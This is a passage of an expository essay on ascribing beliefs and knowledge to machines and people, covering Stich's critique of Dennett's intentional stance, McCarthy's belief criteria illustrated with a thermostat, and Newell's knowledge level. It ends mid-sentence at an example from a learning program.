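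After finding a fault by physical means, an observer can sometimes return to the intentional stance. For example, on an electronic chessboard with a sensor under each square, a dead sensor at e1 would leave White's rook on that square out of the computer's records. The observer can then say that the computer took the knight because it didn't know about the rook, and that it reasoned well from a false belief.

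### People who reason badly

We can usually describe what people believe, even though they have limited memory and make mistakes in reasoning. On Dennett's account, one might expect these limits to often make their beliefs impossible to describe. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an early-1980s essay reprinted in his collected papers, Stich (2011) argued that this mismatch counts heavily against building rationality into the idea of belief.

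In one of his cases, an astronaut sets the controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. Perhaps the computer was down and he made a mistake working out the setting by hand. Or perhaps he knew that an asteroid was pulling on the craft but forgot to allow for it. Both explanations are ordinary, yet they describe an agent who fails to believe what his other beliefs imply. An ideally rational system never does that, so if belief requires ideal rationality, neither explanation makes sense.

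Desires raise the same difficulty. In an example from Stich, Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, and he buys a chocolate bar anyway. Brown collects spiders that are worthless and that even he doesn't find very pretty, and he spends his holiday in the Nevada heat looking for one more. Brown plainly wants the spider, though it is odd to say that he *ought* to want it.

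Stich also thought that Dennett was wrong about which revision comes first. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich first supposes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. Psychologists who study errors in reasoning likewise assume that someone who gets a difficult puzzle wrong has reasoned badly. Stich writes in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that much of what they have found "would appall Aristotle", and they report it in terms of what people believe and infer.

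People suspect hidden motives when they find it hard to imagine making an error themselves. Stich contrasted two factory employees after an explosion. Oscar, a safety engineer, had data that logically implied a danger sign, but nobody could have seen this until a mathematician proved a theorem six months later. Everyone would excuse him. Otto's job was to order an evacuation if a red light flashed. He says that he had memorised the instruction and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to give the order. Nobody would accept this, and investigators would suspect that he had been asleep or had some sinister reason. Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they knew, but only Otto's failure makes people doubt the description of his beliefs. Stich concluded that we ascribe beliefs by comparing other people with ourselves, not with an ideal.

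Stich considered two replies Dennett could make. One, the hard line, keeps the ideal of rationality and treats departures from it as rare or impossible to describe coherently. Dennett had sometimes supported this with evolution, arguing that natural selection favours creatures with mostly true beliefs. Stich replied that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to treat all similar food as poisonous, even if most of it is safe. A method of reasoning can also be invalid and still give the right answer in the conditions where the animal normally lives. Dennett could define "rational" as whatever natural selection favours, but then a predictor would have to study the animal's physiology, surroundings and history before using the stance, which was attractive because it avoided that work.

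The soft line allows for imperfect intentional systems with specified weaknesses, such as a poor memory. Stich preferred it, but in 1971 Dennett had compared the idea to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game with up to some fixed number of illegal moves counts as legal. Weak players who make three illegal moves a game without noticing are still playing ordinary chess, but badly. Dennett had softened his position by 1981. In "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology", which Stich quotes, he accepted that people correct their ascriptions using what they have learned about one another, but insisted that this learning rests on a framework of norms.

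In "Making Sense of Ourselves", Dennett replied to Stich that the lemonade seller's beliefs are clear enough except at the point of the mistake. We expect the boy to be surprised and embarrassed when he hears that the change was two cents short, because he thinks he gave the right amount and doesn't want to cheat. But no set of beliefs and desires makes the mistake reasonable, so we need another level of description to explain it. Dennett used "rational" as a general term of approval for ways of thinking, and held that no fixed set of rules defines it. He denied that it means believing every logical consequence of one's beliefs, or doing whatever evolution favours.

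His point about the slip is a good one. "He isn't good at sums" describes the boy's ability, not a belief of his, so Stich's own explanation already relies partly on the design stance. The astronaut's case is similar, since "He knew about the asteroid but forgot to allow for it" ascribes a belief and then reports a lapse that the belief can't explain. In ordinary speech, people move between the two stances within a sentence, and Stich is right that nobody finds this difficult.

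Loosening the word "rational" creates a bigger problem for Dennett. If it means only "thinking of a kind we approve of", the assumption of rationality is as vague as our approval, and Stich doubted that we often have a clear view of what a creature ought to believe. It is unclear, for example, whether Nixon ought to have believed that he would not be impeached, or whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or merely that there is food. In such cases the assumption does little to narrow the prediction, and the predictor relies instead on what she would think herself, much as Stich described.

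In chess, the intentional stance is still very informative, because the rules and the aim of the game settle what counts as a good move. A weak player facing a strong program can predict its move better by asking a second strong program for the best move than by considering what she would play herself. To predict a beginner's move, she needs to remember how beginners go wrong. Stich quotes Dennett's example of such a prediction in a footnote: "He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen".

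## McCarthy's tests for a good ascription of belief

Someone using Dennett's intentional stance works out what a system ought to believe, but Stich doubted that people often know this. McCarthy instead supposed that someone had already proposed a set of beliefs for a machine, and asked how to tell whether the proposal was good.

### One mental quality at a time

McCarthy asked when a customer could legitimately say of a machine, in the same sense as he would of a person, that it knows he wants a reservation to Boston and can give it to him, but won't. When he says this about a clerk, it tells us that repeating his request won't help, because the clerk has understood it, and neither will waiting for a free seat, because there already is one. He needs to find out why the clerk is refusing. The complaint gives the same information about a machine if the request has reached it, a seat is free,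 and only some rule or goal stops the booking. If the machine has lost its connection to the airline, the complaint is wrong because the machine can't make the reservation.

Anyone making the complaint ascribes knowledge, an ability and a refusal to a machine, which might have any of these without the others. McCarthy preferred to ascribe such qualities separately instead of combining them in a concept of mind, because the machines of his day had "rather varied little minds". He didn't try to answer people who said that a machine must also do something else before anyone could speak of its mental qualities. A thermostat can therefore have beliefs without a sense of humour, which he thought much harder to model. He was generous about which machines could have some mental quality, but tried to be strict about the criteria for each quality.

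### Which states go with which beliefs

McCarthy wrote B(s, p) to mean that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. Someone who knows how a particular machine works can define B for it directly by saying which of its states go with which sentences. McCarthy called this a first-order structural definition. It is structural because it refers to the machine's internal state, and ad hoc because it covers only that machine.

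A general first-order definition would be a single formula, B(W, M, s, p), that worked for any machine M in any world W. McCarthy didn't see how to write one and thought it impossible, though he had no proof. The difficulty is that the same voltage in a memory cell might represent the belief that a room is cold in one machine and the belief that an account is empty in another, depending on how the whole machine works and where it is. It's hard to imagine a formula that could cover every possible design.

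McCarthy therefore used a second-order definition, which applies to predicates rather than to states and sentences, as a first-order definition does. He wrote β(W, M, B) for the claim that the predicate B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. By "good" he meant that the beliefs B ascribes to M agree with our ideas of what M would believe, whether or not those beliefs are true. For example, if a thermostat has a lamp under it, B should ascribe to it the false belief that the room is warm.

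The definition of β gives criteria for criticising a whole assignment of beliefs, so deciding whether a machine holds a particular belief takes an extra step. McCarthy proposed that a machine believes *p* in state *s* if every reasonably good predicate B ascribes *p* to it in that state. Suppose one good predicate for a thermostat ascribes only "the room is too cold", while another adds "the temperature is 17 degrees". The thermostat then definitely believes that the room is too cold, and the belief about 17 degrees is optional.

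There may be no B that meets the criteria, or more than one, although McCarthy expected, by analogy with breaking a code, that serious rivals would almost never turn up. He also hoped logicians would prove that some second-order definitions can't be reduced to first-order ones, and he guessed that many philosophical arguments against reducing the mental to the physical were rough sketches of such a proof. For example, Donald Davidson argued that nobody could define an artificial man's mental qualities in physical terms, even with full details of how the man was built. McCarthy took this to show only that those qualities have no first-order definition.

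### Why he didn't define belief by behaviour

Philosophers have often preferred to define mental qualities by behaviour, so that a system has a quality if it behaves in a certain way or is disposed to. McCarthy saw the appeal of these behavioural definitions, since they don't postulate anything unobservable. But one mental quality can keep another from showing in behaviour. In his example, I may think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so.

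He also imagined a determined behaviourist trying to figure out an electronic computer. The behaviourist would fail if he tried to define its qualities by behaviour one at a time. He would have to postulate a memory, an arithmetic unit, a control structure and an input-output system all at once before he could make predictions to test by experiment.

McCarthy's "clincher" argument that a belief can't consist in behaviour came from program design. Programmers build beliefs into a program to get certain behaviour, but they could have got the same behaviour in other ways, and sometimes a program with the right beliefs fails to produce it.

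McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, answered the objection that a definition in terms of internal states is useless to someone who can't see inside the machine. He replied that anyone analysing a program from the outside would postulate internal states to account for what it did. He admitted that this makes mistakes more likely, and added, "That's just too bad; we have to do it." Much of a machine's state is irrelevant to what it believes, so he didn't want to identify mental states with machine states. His B only has to assign some set of beliefs to each machine state, and it can assign the same set to many states.

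### Seven criteria and a thermostat

McCarthy's simple thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when it is a degree above. In between, it leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy gave it three possible beliefs. With the dial at 20°C, they work like this:

| Room temperature | Belief | Message to the furnace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 19°C | The room is too cold | Heat on |
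| 19°C to 21°C | The room is OK | None |
| Above 21°C | The room is too hot | Heat off |

The thermostat also has one goal, that the room should be OK. McCarthy ascribed nothing else to it. It has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on. A room at 20°C may be warming up with the furnace running or cooling down with it off, and the thermostat has the same belief in both cases. John Searle later attacked even this modest ascription, in the dispute over whether ascribed beliefs are real.

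McCarthy then listed seven things he would like a belief predicate to do. One is to include the fairly obvious consequences of the beliefs it ascribes. This is easy for the thermostat, because it does no reasoning and has nothing to infer from its three sentences. It is harder for a trip planner. If the planner believes that the last flight left at nine and that it is now ten, a good predicate should also ascribe to it the belief that the traveller needs another way to get to Boston.

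Beliefs should also change in a reasonable way. A new belief should follow from old ones, at least plausibly, or come from an observation or a message, and the whole set shouldn't change too quickly. The thermostat easily meets this criterion because all its beliefs come from observing the temperature.

McCarthy wanted the ascribed beliefs to be as consistent as possible, but accepted that we sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines and people. Even then, there should be areas of consistency, especially among beliefs that are true or false purely because of what the words mean. He said the thermostat's beliefs are consistent because they are independent of one another. That isn't quite right, since a room can't be both too cold and too hot. They are consistent because each of the thermostat's states corresponds to exactly one of the three beliefs.

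Rationality is the criterion that does most to connect belief with behaviour. McCarthy treated goals as beliefs of the form "It would be good if...", and asked that the machine do what it believes will achieve its goals. The more of the machine's behaviour a belief predicate explains in this way, the better. Suppose someone swapped two of the beliefs in the table, so that the thermostat believed a cold room was too hot. It would then call for heat in a room it believed was too hot, which is irrational if its goal is for the room to be OK. Rationality therefore rules out the swap, as long as the goal stays the same.

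The thermostat doesn't strictly meet this criterion either. To do what it *believes* will achieve its goal, it would need to believe that its messages bring heat, and McCarthy explicitly gave it no beliefs beyond the three. He said only that its beliefs lead to action in accordance with its goal, so the describer, not the thermostat, needs to know that furnaces heat rooms.

If a machine communicates, McCarthy wanted its assertions to be among its beliefs, unless we are ascribing to it a goal that involves lying. He said that the thermostat sends only commands, which he left out of the discussion. Its messages could become more like sentences without its decisions about turning the heat on and off getting any harder. In *Dennett's "The intentional stance"* (McCarthy 1990), a set of notes on Dennett's book, the thermostat shares a line with several thermometers and a furnace that can also refill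 its own water tank, so it has to specify which message it is sending and to whom. If the owner may later install new kinds of furnace, it needs an even more flexible language.

Sometimes we also want to ascribe beliefs about the machine's own state of mind, such as a program's belief that it doesn't know how to fly to Boston. McCarthy required such beliefs only where they are needed. A program that checks whether it has some information, and requests it if not, has simple beliefs of this kind. The thermostat may believe that the room is too hot, but it has no beliefs about its own beliefs.

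Finally, a good predicate ascribes no unnecessary beliefs. McCarthy preferred B₁ to B₂ when B₂ ascribes every belief that B₁ does and more, but B₁ accounts for all the same outputs and changes of state. This rules out ascribing beliefs about Waterloo to the thermostat. We could add "Wellington won" to its beliefs in every state without contradicting anything it does, but the addition would explain nothing. McCarthy pointed out that stones have no beliefs at all by this criterion, and the same is true of Dennett's lectern.

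The simpler ascription is better only if it explains as much. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, we could say that it wants to eat dark objects and has made no mistake. McCarthy allowed this reading in his notes, but he thought it explained less about the frog than a model in which the frog is trying to satisfy its hunger.

McCarthy also considered a thermostat with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He couldn't say which version was better in general, but he preferred to ascribe beliefs about the actual temperature when considering errors in the thermometer. Suppose the room is at 17°C and the heat won't come on. In the three-belief version, we can say only that the thermostat thinks the room is OK or too hot. In the richer version, it may think that the room is at 24°C, which suggests that a lamp on the shelf below is warming the thermometer.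 Or it may be right about the 17°C but think that the room should be at 15°C, in which case someone has knocked the dial.

The criteria can conflict, and McCarthy gave them no weights. He admitted that they were vague and thought they should stay fairly vague, because we want to ascribe belief in a family of different cases. If programmers build a machine that stores sentences explicitly and reasons from them, a predicate that ascribes those sentences as beliefs should satisfy his criteria. McCarthy said he would be embarrassed if a predicate that ascribed an entirely different set of beliefs satisfied them equally well or better.

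### The thermostat with cut wires

A thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut is harder to judge. It can't change the temperature, so a strict behaviourist might say that it no longer believes anything. The structural definition still applies, because the metal strip still bends and the same states still correspond to the same beliefs. But the rationality criterion seems to fail, since nothing the thermostat does now brings the room closer to OK.

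McCarthy kept the ascription because a repairer could use it. He said we are entitled to distinguish between a broken temperature control system and a collection of parts. A collection of parts can't be broken, since it is just whatever parts are there. When we call the parts a broken control system, we are saying what they are supposed to do and what they would do if someone reconnected the wires.

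That last clause is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. McCarthy also needed counterfactuals for intentions, because he wanted to call a machine's output a deliberate action if the output would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. But a program's intentions aren't a separate part that we can change while leaving everything else the same. Countless physical states would count as the program intending something else, and they differ from one another in many other ways.

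### Approximate theories

McCarthy's solution was to define such concepts only within a simplified theory. Take a detailed theory T, in which *s* is the complete state of the world, and a simpler theory T′ with a much sparser state *s′*. T′ applies to some states of the world and not to others. Whenever it applies, some *s′* corresponds to the detailed state:

∀s. (atp(s, T′) ⊃ ∃s′. corr(s, s′))

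Here *atp* means that T′ is applicable in state *s*, and *corr* means that the two states correspond. Some quantities have the same value in both theories, so that f(s) = f′(s′). But T′ may also contain quantities with no counterpart in T, such as an intention. Someone might define an intention in terms of the detailed state, but McCarthy expected the definition to look arbitrary, because people have only used the concept inside the simpler theory.

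The simpler theory is useful because we can change one thing in it and leave the others alone. McCarthy called this a Cartesian product structure, after the coordinates of a point on a graph. In his example, a quantity *u* depends on *x*, *y* and *z* by a rule *f*, where f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. Now *x*, *y* and *z* are all 1, so *u* is 3. Within the theory, "if *x* were 2, *u* would be 5" is true, because it means changing *x* and nothing else. It may not be true of the world, where someone could argue that if *x* had been 2, *y* would have been 3, and then *u* might have been anything.

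Only some counterfactuals get a truth value this way. *Counterfactuals and Approximate Theories* (McCarthy, 1986) gives the example of a point with coordinates (1, 2, 3). "If *x* were 7, its distance from the origin would be 20" is false, since the distance would be √62, or about 7.9. But it isn't clear how to evaluate "if its distance from (2, 2, 2) were 5, its distance from the origin would be 10", because many points satisfy the condition and the coordinates don't determine which one to use. McCarthy was happy to leave such sentences without a truth value.

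His favourite example came from skiing. Two instructors see a beginner fall. One says he wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees in the turn, and the other says he fell because he didn't put his weight on his downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree on which of them was right. In the 1979 version of the example they decide it was the knees, and in the 1986 version the downhill ski. Their answer affects what they teach the student next.

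The instructors can agree because they share a theory of skiing. In the 1986 version, the theory treats a skier as a collection of masses with joints. From the slope and his joint movements, they can work out that he may fall or that he won't, though for some movements the theory doesn't determine the outcome. The theory doesn't predict which movements he will make, so the instructors can substitute a movement with bent knees and work out what would follow.

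In *Definitions Relative to an Approximate Theory*, McCarthy (1975) described how to make the change. He treated the skier's will, the skier's body and the outside world as separate devices that send signals to one another. To ask what would have happened if the skier had acted differently, we disconnect the will from the body and feed in another command from outside. We can interpret "had it intended otherwise" in the same way, by replacing the machine's intention, leaving everything else in the simple theory as it was, and seeing whether the output changes.

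The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis held that a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the closest possible world where its condition is met. McCarthy objected that they gave a programmer no way to find that world. The ski instructors don't use this method either, since neither of them imagines a whole world. McCarthy thought their judgement was still objective, because years of separate experience had led them both to much the same theory.

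Costello and McCarthy developed the idea further in *Useful Counterfactuals* (1999), pointing out that counterfactuals let a reasoner learn from experiences it almost had. A driver who accepts that he would have crashed if another car had come over the hill will be more careful about overtaking. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, reviewing the paper, agreed that something must stay fixed when we change one thing, but asked how to find the right coordinates in a given story. In their reply, Costello and McCarthy agreed that their theorem comparing the two approaches didn't address where these structures come from.

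McCarthy offered no general way to choose the simple theory, which is a problem for anyone ascribing intentions. Suppose the reservation machine refuses to book a seat because it believes the flight is full. If we change its intention but not that belief, the machine tries to sell a seat it thinks doesn't exist. If we change the belief too, we are describing a machine that had different information, and the refusal no longer looks like stubbornness. The theory has to settle which of these we mean. Pearl's answer was to hold fixed the mechanisms that produce events. To ask what would have happened if one member of a firing squad hadn't shot, we alter only the mechanism that made him obey the captain. The captain still gives the order, the others still shoot, and the prisoner still dies.

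McCarthy thought it was progress just to separate the question of whether an action was free under a theory from the question of whether to accept the theory. People can settle the first while they still argue about the second. In the theory he had in mind, a machine acts when it comes to believe "I should do X now". The action was free if changing that belief to "I shouldn't do X now" would have stopped it.

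McCarthy warned that a concept like deliberate action may seem to vanish when examined too closely. His example in *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories* is the United States government, which in 1990 wanted Iraq to leave Kuwait. People correctly inferred that it would do something about it, though nobody could have defined "the United States wants" in terms of the thoughts of particular officials. Only someone who knew all the decision-makers well might have managed without the phrase.

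An approximate theory also works only under certain conditions. McCarthy compared mental-level descriptions to the data sheet for a flip-flop, a circuit that stores a single bit. The manufacturer says what the circuit will do if the voltage, temperature and signal timing are within stated limits. Outside those limits, it doesn't even promise that two flip-flops will behave alike. Similarly, we can predict a system from its beliefs and goals only if it starts in a suitable state and gets suitable inputs.

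### What a chess program believes

McCarthy wanted more from an ascription of belief than successful prediction. Dennett had held that being a true believer consists entirely in being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. In his notes on Dennett's book, McCarthy replied that someone might predict the paths of the planets perfectly without ever learning that energy and momentum are conserved. He also wanted to be able to say that nothing he said could convince a certain person that 2 + 2 = 5. This claim covers everything he might say, so predicting one reply doesn't establish it.

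McCarthy disagreed with Dennett most sharply over chess programs, which he thought had almost no general beliefs about chess. He said that no program in 1979 could represent the fact that Black has a backward pawn (one that has fallen behind its neighbouring pawns, so that they can't protect it) and that White might cramp Black's position by putting pressure on it. To believe this, a program would need rules for drawing the conclusion in the right positions, and the conclusion would have to guide which moves the program examined.

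McCarthy similarly argued that many programs could use modus ponens, the rule for inferring "q" from "if p then q" and "p". But to *believe* it, a program would need a language for talking about sentences and would have to be able to reason about its own ability to use new facts.

In the chess position from the previous section, Black's rook had to guard the back row because the king was trapped behind its own pawns. A program that tries out moves and replies will discover that taking the knight allows checkmate, so we can say that it believes this. McCarthy's economy criterion rules out adding the general belief that a trapped king is in danger along the back row, because the search already explains the move. The extra belief would also lead to bad predictions. An opponent who ascribed it would expect the program to make an escape square for its king in good time, but a program without that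 belief would have no such reason to move a pawn until its search found a checkmate.

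## Newell's knowledge level

A chess program with the rules, the position and a procedure for trying out moves can work out that taking the knight allows checkmate, even though its memory contains no statement of this before the search starts. Newell proposed a new level of description, the *knowledge level*, directly above the *symbol level* of programs and data structures. He wanted to describe what such a program has before it searches, and how that differs from the data structures an engineer would find inside it.

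### Knowledge and representation

Researchers in artificial intelligence used "representation" almost as a technical term, for data structures and the operations that read and write them. They used "knowledge" loosely, for whatever a representation has. Newell thought the field was confused about both and gave evidence from its recent history.

People tended to think that the real intelligence lay in representation. Newell's example is the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover a chessboard with two opposite corner squares removed. There are far too many arrangements to try them all. But the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Nobody knew how to get a program to find this better representation, and some concluded that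 finding it must take a new kind of intelligence.

Another sign was the reputation of logic. In 1965 Alan Robinson published resolution, a method for proving theorems by machine, and many people hoped it would serve as a general reasoning engine. Within about five years, it was clear that resolution could not prove theorems that people find hard. Many researchers then decided logic itself was bad for artificial intelligence. In 1980 Ronald Brachman and Brian Smith published some eighty replies to a long questionnaire on knowledge representation, and the replies showed no consensus on any substantive question.

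The knowledge level separates what a system knows from how it stores and uses that knowledge. Anyone who understands the rules of the domino puzzle and the shape of the board has the knowledge the puzzle requires, and counting colours is a quick way to use it. Resolution failed as a way of processing symbols, but that doesn't count against using logic to analyse what a system knows. Newell once publicly suggested to McCarthy that logic was a tool only for this analysis, not for an agent's own reasoning, and McCarthy "denied it flat out".

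### An agent with no parts to arrange

Newell described the new level by the same attributes as the levels below it:

| Attribute | Symbol level | Knowledge level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole system | Computer | Agent |
| Medium | Symbols and expressions | Knowledge |
| Components | Memories and operations | Goals, actions and a body |
| Composition laws | Designation and association | None |
| Behaviour law | Sequential interpretation | Principle of rationality |

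The body is whatever physical system the agent acts through. It can be arbitrarily complex, because the knowledge level covers only the agent's ability to make it act. The agent's stock of knowledge has no format and no maximum size, so Newell avoided calling it a memory.

The knowledge level has no composition laws, one of four features that Newell called surprises because they break a pattern shared by all the lower levels. Systems at those levels differ because of their structure, but at the knowledge level every agent has the same parts, joined in the same way, and its behaviour depends only on what it knows, what it wants and what it can do. Newell defined the level this way so that an observer could predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its internal structure.

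Under the law of behaviour, the *principle of rationality*, if an agent "has knowledge that one of its actions will lead ...", it "will select that action". One of Newell's everyday examples is "Sure, he'll fix it. He knows about cars." The speaker predicts the repair from the man's knowledge and willingness to help, without knowing how he will find the fault.

This law is also surprising because it connects everything the agent knows and wants directly to its actions, without giving a mechanism or building behaviour up from separate components. Newell pointed out that physics has global laws too, such as Fermat's principle that light takes the quickest path between two points. That principle is compatible with an explanation of what happens to the light at each surface along the way. But unlike Fermat's principle, which picks out a best path, the principle of rationality identifies actions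 that lead to a goal without ranking them.

Newell then defined knowledge as "whatever can be ascribed to an agent" so that an observer can compute the agent's behaviour "according to the principle of rationality". He admitted that this definition looks backwards, even perverse. It also looks circular, since agents act on their knowledge, and their knowledge is whatever makes that true. The circularity does little harm as long as the observer ascribes the knowledge before seeing the behaviour. The belief ascribed to Dennett's lectern didn't meet this condition.

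### The observer and the agent

Newell explained the definition with a diagram of an observer and an agent. In one of his examples, a man is waiting in a restaurant for a woman who knows where it is and has said she will meet him there. To predict what she will do, he needs to know what she knows (which Newell called *K*), what her goals are (*G*), what actions she can take and what environment she is in.

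He can find out most of this without knowing anything about her brain. He can see the streets and knows that she can walk or take a taxi. Her knowledge is mostly about the city, which he can look at himself. He can't see her goals, but they are fairly stable, he can infer them from what she has done before, and she has told him the one that matters tonight. He then imagines wanting what she wants and works out what he would do.

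The observer therefore doesn't need a theory of the agent, because he does the computing with his own mind. He only needs to be able to adopt goals that aren't his own and imagine the resulting actions without carrying them out. Newell noted that this isn't trivial and mentioned Jean Piaget's early work on children's egocentrism.

The agent in the diagram actually has a symbol system, *S*, which lets her act as if she had the knowledge *K* and the goals *G*. The observer has another symbol system, *S′*, which lets him calculate what an agent with *K* and *G* would do. There is no further physical object, in her head or his, that is *K*.

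Stich had complained that people using Dennett's stance fall back on what they would think themselves. Newell made this his method. Observers who ascribe to an agent the knowledge in a map, a picture or a text are to ascribe whatever they themselves can get out of it. A taxi driver and a tourist who see the woman studying a map would then ascribe different knowledge to her. It is hard to see how both could be right, especially since Newell held that the knowledge level is more than a point of view.

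### Why nobody can write the knowledge down

At the lower levels, an engineer can always point to the medium, such as the bits in a memory cell. Newell argued that one can't point to *S* as the knowledge in the same way, because no finite structure can capture an agent's knowledge of the world. He illustrated this with a chess position. A player might consider whether the queen can take the pawn, whether it can do so next move, and whether it can if the bishop moves or if the rook is ever taken. For a reasonably intelligent player who wants to win, there is no end to the facts about the position that might affect a move.

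Newell argued that an observer can't say in advance where the list of what the player knows stops, even though the player and the position are both finite. The observer works out what the player might know by considering what he could find out himself, and he can't put a limit on that either. Someone with a model of the player's processing might be able to set a limit, but a knowledge-level description leaves the processing out.

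Newell described an element of knowledge as a link between a situation, a goal and an action that serves the goal. One could imagine an agent's knowledge as a table of these links, which he said would have to be infinite. This seems too strong for a machine with fixed memory. Such a machine has finitely many possible states, so a complete table of its selections would be finite, though far too big to write out. His argument does show that an observer who doesn't know the agent's processing can't draw up the table. The agent doesn't store the table either, and has to generate the entries it needs.

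Knowledge isn't a passive medium like bits or symbols. Anyone can see a list of theorem names on a blackboard or, with a little more trouble, find it in a computer's memory. But the knowledge in the list appears only when some process uses it, so data structures alone are not knowledge.

Newell summed up the relation between the two levels as "Representation = Knowledge + Access", where access is the process that delivers the knowledge when the agent needs it. A telephone directory sorted by name contains the same knowledge as one with the same entries sorted by number, but you can find Mrs Patel's number in seconds in the first and may have to read most of the second. Each representation makes some parts of the knowledge easier to reach than others.

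Newell sorted research by the same distinction. He thought MYCIN, a program for medical diagnosis, mainly contributed knowledge, because it captured what experts know and applied it by a familiar method of reasoning. Hans Berliner radically improved his backgammon program by finding a better way to combine many local evaluations of a position. This taught people about processing but nothing new about backgammon.

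### The lady or the tiger

Unlike a full symbol-level description, a knowledge-level description often doesn't determine what the agent will do. Newell tried to repair this by adding further principles to the principle of rationality.

Suppose a traveller wants to catch a flight and knows that the train, the coach and a taxi would each get her to the airport in time. For Newell, to "select" an action meant only to add it to a set of candidates. Under his principle of *equipotence of acceptable actions*, all three options enter the set on equal terms. An observer can predict that she won't stay at home, but not which of the three she will take.

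If she also wants to spend less than £20, which rules out the taxi, another principle applies. Under *preference of joint goal satisfaction*, the agent chooses from the actions that serve both goals, which is the intersection of the two sets:

{train, coach, taxi} ∩ {train, coach} = {train, coach}

Perhaps she also wants to avoid changing trains with a heavy suitcase, and the train journey involves a change. Only the coach remains, so the observer can predict that she will take it. Newell thought that general goals like saving money or effort often narrow the options to one in this way. The coach may be full, but that affects her choice only if she knows it.

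If she does know it, no way of travelling satisfies all three goals. Newell next allowed agents to prefer one state of affairs to another for its own sake. If she would rather change trains than pay for a taxi, she takes the train.

But the train may be late. Newell mentioned two ways to extend the principle to risk, calculating expected values and minimising the greatest possible loss. Suppose the train costs £15 and the taxi £60, missing the flight would cost her another £300, and one train in ten is late enough to make her miss it. The expected cost of the train is £15 + 0.1 × £300 = £45, so she should take it. But the train could cost her £315 and the taxi at most £60, so to minimise her greatest possible loss she should take the taxi. The principle of rationality gives her no reason to choose one calculation over the other.

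Newell thought that no principle always determines the action, so further additions would not produce one. He illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?". A king discovers that his daughter has a lover and sends the man into an arena with two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a lady he will have to marry. The night before, the princess learns what is behind each door and that the lady is her chief rival in beauty. In the arena she signals a door with a slight nod, and her lover goes straight to it. Stockton ends by asking which door she chose.

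Even an observer with all the princess's knowledge couldn't predict her choice. She knows what each option would lead to, but she wants her lover to live and also wants him not to marry her rival, and nothing guarantees that a higher principle ranks these goals. Newell accepted this because the dilemma is hers and not a defect in the model. She did resolve it, but that doesn't mean anyone could describe at the knowledge level how she did so.

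An economist might say that the princess must have preferred one outcome, and that a full enough list of her preferences would have predicted her nod. Newell addressed this in a footnote. Formal systems of utility can always determine a choice by giving the agent a preference for every combination of circumstances. But this specifies the choices directly, without using the agent's knowledge to connect actions with goals, which he said "actually abandons the enterprise". His criticism is fair if the nod is the only evidence of the princess's preference, but it is too hasty as a judgment of decision theory, which can infer preferences from some choices and use them to predict others.

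Newell called this surprise *radical incompleteness*. He chose the word "radical" because whole ranges of behaviour may have no description at the knowledge level, only at the symbol level or below.

### Knowing everything that follows

The knowledge level gives no prediction about the princess, and it gives a wrong one about someone learning a new branch of mathematics. Newell held that if an agent knows a set of statements, it also knows everything that anyone could infer from them together. A student who has just read the axioms of geometry would therefore know every theorem that follows from them. Philosophers call this the problem of *logical omniscience*. They had often considered the idea that knowledge includes all its consequences, and had generally dropped it because it is easy to find a person who doesn't know something that follows from what she knows.

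Newell kept the idea but called it an approximation. It works well for predicting that someone can find her way to her own bedroom or, if she knows arithmetic, add up a column of figures, but badly for predicting whether she will remember a telephone number she has just looked up or what she will know after a short time with unfamiliar axioms.

Newell expected the complaint that any difficulty can be explained away by calling a theory approximate. He answered that the symbol level provides a second approximation. Research on it had produced models of how an agent searches through possibilities and turns stored structures into a solution, so scientists could explain why a person finds one consequence and misses another. This is a good defence for a program whose workings someone has modelled. It doesn't help the man in the restaurant, who has no such model of his friend and no rule for telling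 when the knowledge-level approximation will work. In Newell's examples where it does work, the reasoning is short or the person has had a lot of practice. That is a useful hint, but it is already a fact about processing.

Inconsistent knowledge causes a worse problem, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. An agent with two contradictory beliefs would know every statement and its negation, so an observer could predict nothing about its behavior. Newell mentioned logics designed to handle contradictions, and the option of using logic only within a limited scope inside a larger system.

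People who predict one another mix the two levels. They know that others forget, so they don't assume that someone still knows everything she once knew. They expect her to draw a conclusion only if she thinks it through, and to think less when she is hurried or under stress. Newell called these *mixed models*. He conceded that they are untidy, because people have only crude ideas about processing, but he thought they often predict better than knowledge alone. We use a mixed model when we say that Stich's astronaut knew about the asteroid but forgot to allow for it.

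Programmers mix the levels in another way when they describe one module of a program as knowing something and sending that knowledge to another. This description treats each module as a small intelligent agent, or homunculus, and would explain nothing if it were the final account. Newell saw no problem as long as someone eventually replaces every such description with a symbol-level one. Even a very simple module can fit a knowledge-level description quite well, because the designer controls its goals and surroundings.

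### Learning that doesn't add knowledge

Newell hardly discussed how an agent's knowledge grows. Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, tried to describe several well-known learning programs in Newell's terms and found that some of them didn't seem to learn anything.

The program LEX solved problems in integral calculus. It started with the standard rules of integration and tried them systematically, so it could solve any solvable problem given enough time and memory. With practice, it learned which rules to try on which problems and became much faster. But by Newell's definition, it had known all the answers from the beginning. Dietterich called this kind of improvement *symbol-level learning*, because it doesn't show at the knowledge level.

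A second program, MRS, stored facts and answered questions about them. From the facts that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, it could confirm that Socrates is mortal. It couldn't determine whether Homer is mortal until someone added the fact that Homer is a man. The knowledge level describes MRS well because new knowledge comes from outside the program, which then knows whatever follows from it.

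AQ11 worked out general rules from examples. Suppose it sees these three objects:

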